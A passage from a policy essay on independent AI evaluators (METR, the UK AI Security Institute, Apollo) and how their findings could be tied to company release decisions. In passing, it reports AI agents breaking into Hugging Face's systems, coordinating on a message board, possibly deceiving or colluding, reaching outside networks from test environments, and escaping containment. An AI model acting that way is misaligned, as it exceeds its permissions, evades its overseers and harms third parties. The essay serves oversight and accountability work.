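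The two models that OpenAI had rated Critical passed the test, and the one it had rated below Critical failed. The institute said the results supported the Critical rating. But the network had no security staff defending it, and the models had their safeguards switched off and got a head start from a setup error. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

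The results reached at least one other body quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that by the next day the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Both bodies belong to the same government, which probably helped.

This is the best example so far of an evaluator's finding matching a decision, but the finding did not cause the decision. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and chose the consequences, which were release conditions rather than a halt. Even if the institute had found that a model rated High could break into Zero Energy every time, no rule would have required OpenAI to change the rating.

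OpenAI's threshold was also the wrong measure for July's Hugging Face break-in, because it covered only what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, was rated High. Capability thresholds should be paired with thresholds for what models have actually done, such as reaching a network without permission.

Disagreement is a harder test of a trigger, and METR and Anthropic disagreed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

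METR could publish that view, 16 weeks after the date in question, but it could not settle the matter. An early warning is meant to come before the danger. If a company may wait until everyone agrees it has crossed the line, most of the warning time is gone.

### The people in between

Evaluators also learn a lot from the employees they deal with. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

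OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it.

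All three denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to a news site. In a joint letter on 8 October, they wrote that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the episode to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, but it could also use secrecy rules as a pretext for dismissals. The evidence of fear among the staff comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed, who have a stake in the dispute. The worst outcome they predicted had not happened by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee. But that work may have begun before the dismissals.

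Whichever account is true, the arrangement put one employee in a dangerous position. Someone whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions will eventually say something that a manager thinks they shouldn't have. The company and the evaluator could agree in writing what the contact may share, and treat those disclosures as authorised. The agreement could also require the company to tell the evaluator why if it removed the contact. Pilots who report honest mistakes to NASA have some protection from punishment, but an employee dealing with METR has no comparable protection.

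### The seven questions

| Question | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May | METR on Anthropic's threshold, November | UK cyber tests, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, four companies | Yes, Anthropic | Yes, OpenAI and the UK's cyber centre |
| Did it name an action and a date? | Regular outside assessments, with no date | No, but the threshold was the company's own | No, but OpenAI had already tied safeguards to the rating |
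| Who would bear the cost of acting? | The companies | Anthropic | OpenAI and organisations with weak defences |
| Who had to prove their case? | People who saw a danger | People who thought the models had crossed the line | Hardly anyone disputed it |
| Did the addressee owe an answer? | No | No | No |
| Could the sender go over the addressee's head? | Only to the public and Congress | Only to the public and Congress | Yes, to ministers |
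| Had earlier alarms proved false? | Earlier misbehaviour had done little known harm | No clear case | No, the July break-in was real |

Every column has the same answer to the fifth question, although two of the three findings came from unusually good access.

### Connecting findings to decisions

More access would improve evaluators' findings, but the trials in American cities suggest that organizations also need an existing routine they can change in response. An AI company already has a routine for deciding whether to release a model or restart a test. Evaluators' findings should feed into those decisions, with the consequences of each possible result written down before the evaluation.

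A developer could commit that, if an evaluator finds a listed capability in a model, it will add the safeguards for that capability level before anyone outside a small team uses the model. If the evaluator and the developer disagree about whether a model has reached a level, the developer should assume it has while a second evaluator checks, because the safeguards are easy to remove later.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some reviews start automatically after a major release or a serious incident. It also proposes attaching assumptions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when the assumptions no longer hold. Under such a rule, METR's reassurance about agents in February and March would have expired when OpenAI began testing a much stronger model, and someone would have had to request a new assessment.

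A trigger covers only the dangers that somebody listed. For other dangers, each company should name one executive who must answer an evaluator's findings in writing, within 14 days if the danger is current. Naming one person keeps warnings from getting lost between departments, as Bert Dunn's reactor memo did. That executive should not also be responsible for the release schedule.

The evaluator should then grade the company's reply publicly, as the NTSB does, and check later whether the company did what it said it would. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full, unredacted audit report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A director who has read both the finding and the reply can overrule an executive, and can't later claim ignorance.

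The evaluator also needs to state its confidence in a form the executive can use. "Plausible" could mean 10% or 60%. The break-even probability for pausing OpenAI's tests in June was about one in four, so a manager who read "plausible" as 10% would have continued them and one who read it as 60% would have paused them. A range such as "between 20% and 50%" would have given both managers the same estimate.

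### Publishing, and going over the company's head

Anthropic's newest terms separate the right to publish conclusions from the right to publish evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the right to publish evidence matters more than it seems, because the science of losing control of AI is young, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra was one of METR's investigators after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), but her essay gives only her own views.

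Her argument limits what anyone should conclude from evaluators' verdicts, though it doesn't make evaluators useless. An outside reader who sees "risk is low" and none of the evidence is trusting six people's judgment. Companies have real secrets, so a better compromise would let a second evaluator, such as the UK institute, see the redacted material and say whether it supports the conclusion. Evaluators can also report plain facts that don't depend on settled science, such as a model's escape from a test environment.

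METR's terms in May let a company leave the project silently. This creates a serious bias, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave, and readers would never learn that it had taken part. An evaluator should publish the list of participants at the start.

When a company ignores a finding, METR can turn only to the press or Congress. Its president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, 81 days after agents entered Hugging Face's systems. He told senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Testimony can influence future laws, but it is too slow to affect a test that is already running.

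A regulator could act faster, but the United States has none for this purpose. Common Dreams quotes two experts who said that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR. In July a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. California's legislature has advanced its own framework for independent verification in SB 813, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

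### Investigating after something goes wrong

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and ask whether the company's planned fix addressed it.

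For a full investigation, evaluators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought this might take weeks or months and suggested publishing a narrower investigation first. Its own investigation at OpenAI the following month was narrow.

The proposal covers the models' behaviour better than the company's. Investigating only the two areas it lists would not have uncovered the most useful fact about the summer, that a team had seen the agents' message board a month before the responders did. Investigators also need to ask who noticed earlier signs, whom they told and what happened next. Staff interviews and the company's messages would help answer these questions.

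Evaluators already on site might not have to reconstruct all this afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support the argument. An evaluator who heard about the message board from one team in May could have recognised it when another team found it on 27 June. Somebody would still have had to tell the evaluator, and six people can't follow everything in a large company.

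### The case against stronger evaluators

A company can withdraw the access it gives an evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators, which makes it more embarrassing to dismiss one. But a company could keep that pledge and still replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. A law could require large developers to have an evaluator, set minimum terms for access and publication, and make companies explain publicly why they changed evaluators.

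The charge of capture is also partly true. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force many METR staff to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic. The softened passages in the *Frontier Risk Report* show how such closeness can weaken a report, although readers know about them only because METR admitted them. Still, while its team had desks at Anthropic, METR was willing to say that the company might have crossed its own threshold.

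Keeping evaluators at a distance can also make officials less likely to listen to them. At Pinatubo, officials listened partly because the volcanologists already knew the civil defence office. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the relationship but regulating it, by requiring disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and companies. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms.

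Evaluators create risks of their own for the companies they test. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys, though the key worked only for public models and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems from an outside evaluation partner's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. An evaluator that can require companies to respond to its findings should accept the same duty itself, and the UK institute's account of its 17 unsanctioned actions is a good start.

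False alarms would delay useful models. Suppose companies release 20 major models a year, one of them dangerous, and an evaluator catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It would raise about two false alarms and one real one a year. If checking each alarm held up a release for two weeks, the false alarms would cause about four weeks of delay a year across the whole industry.

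Delay and restriction can do harm beyond lost sales, though. Covino and colleagues note that Hugging Face found that restrictions on the leading companies' models hampered its defence during the attack. A trigger that limits access to a dangerous skill should therefore give defenders a quick way to get it. An evaluator should also publish its record of false alarms, so that companies can judge whether a warning justifies a two-week delay.

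Once a body can delay a product worth billions of dollars, companies and politicians will try to influence it. By one member's account, the FASB, which sets US accounting standards, held back for years under pressure from companies and regulators. Politics has already affected AI evaluators that lack this power. In 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

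The best protection is to keep the evaluator's job narrow, as American aviation does with the NTSB. The evaluator would report whether a model had reached a published threshold, and a regulator answerable to elected politicians would decide what followed. Politicians could still overrule the regulator or move the threshold, but they would have to do so in public. If the threshold were secret, they could move it without anyone outside the government knowing, which is a good reason for the White House to publish its evaluation framework.
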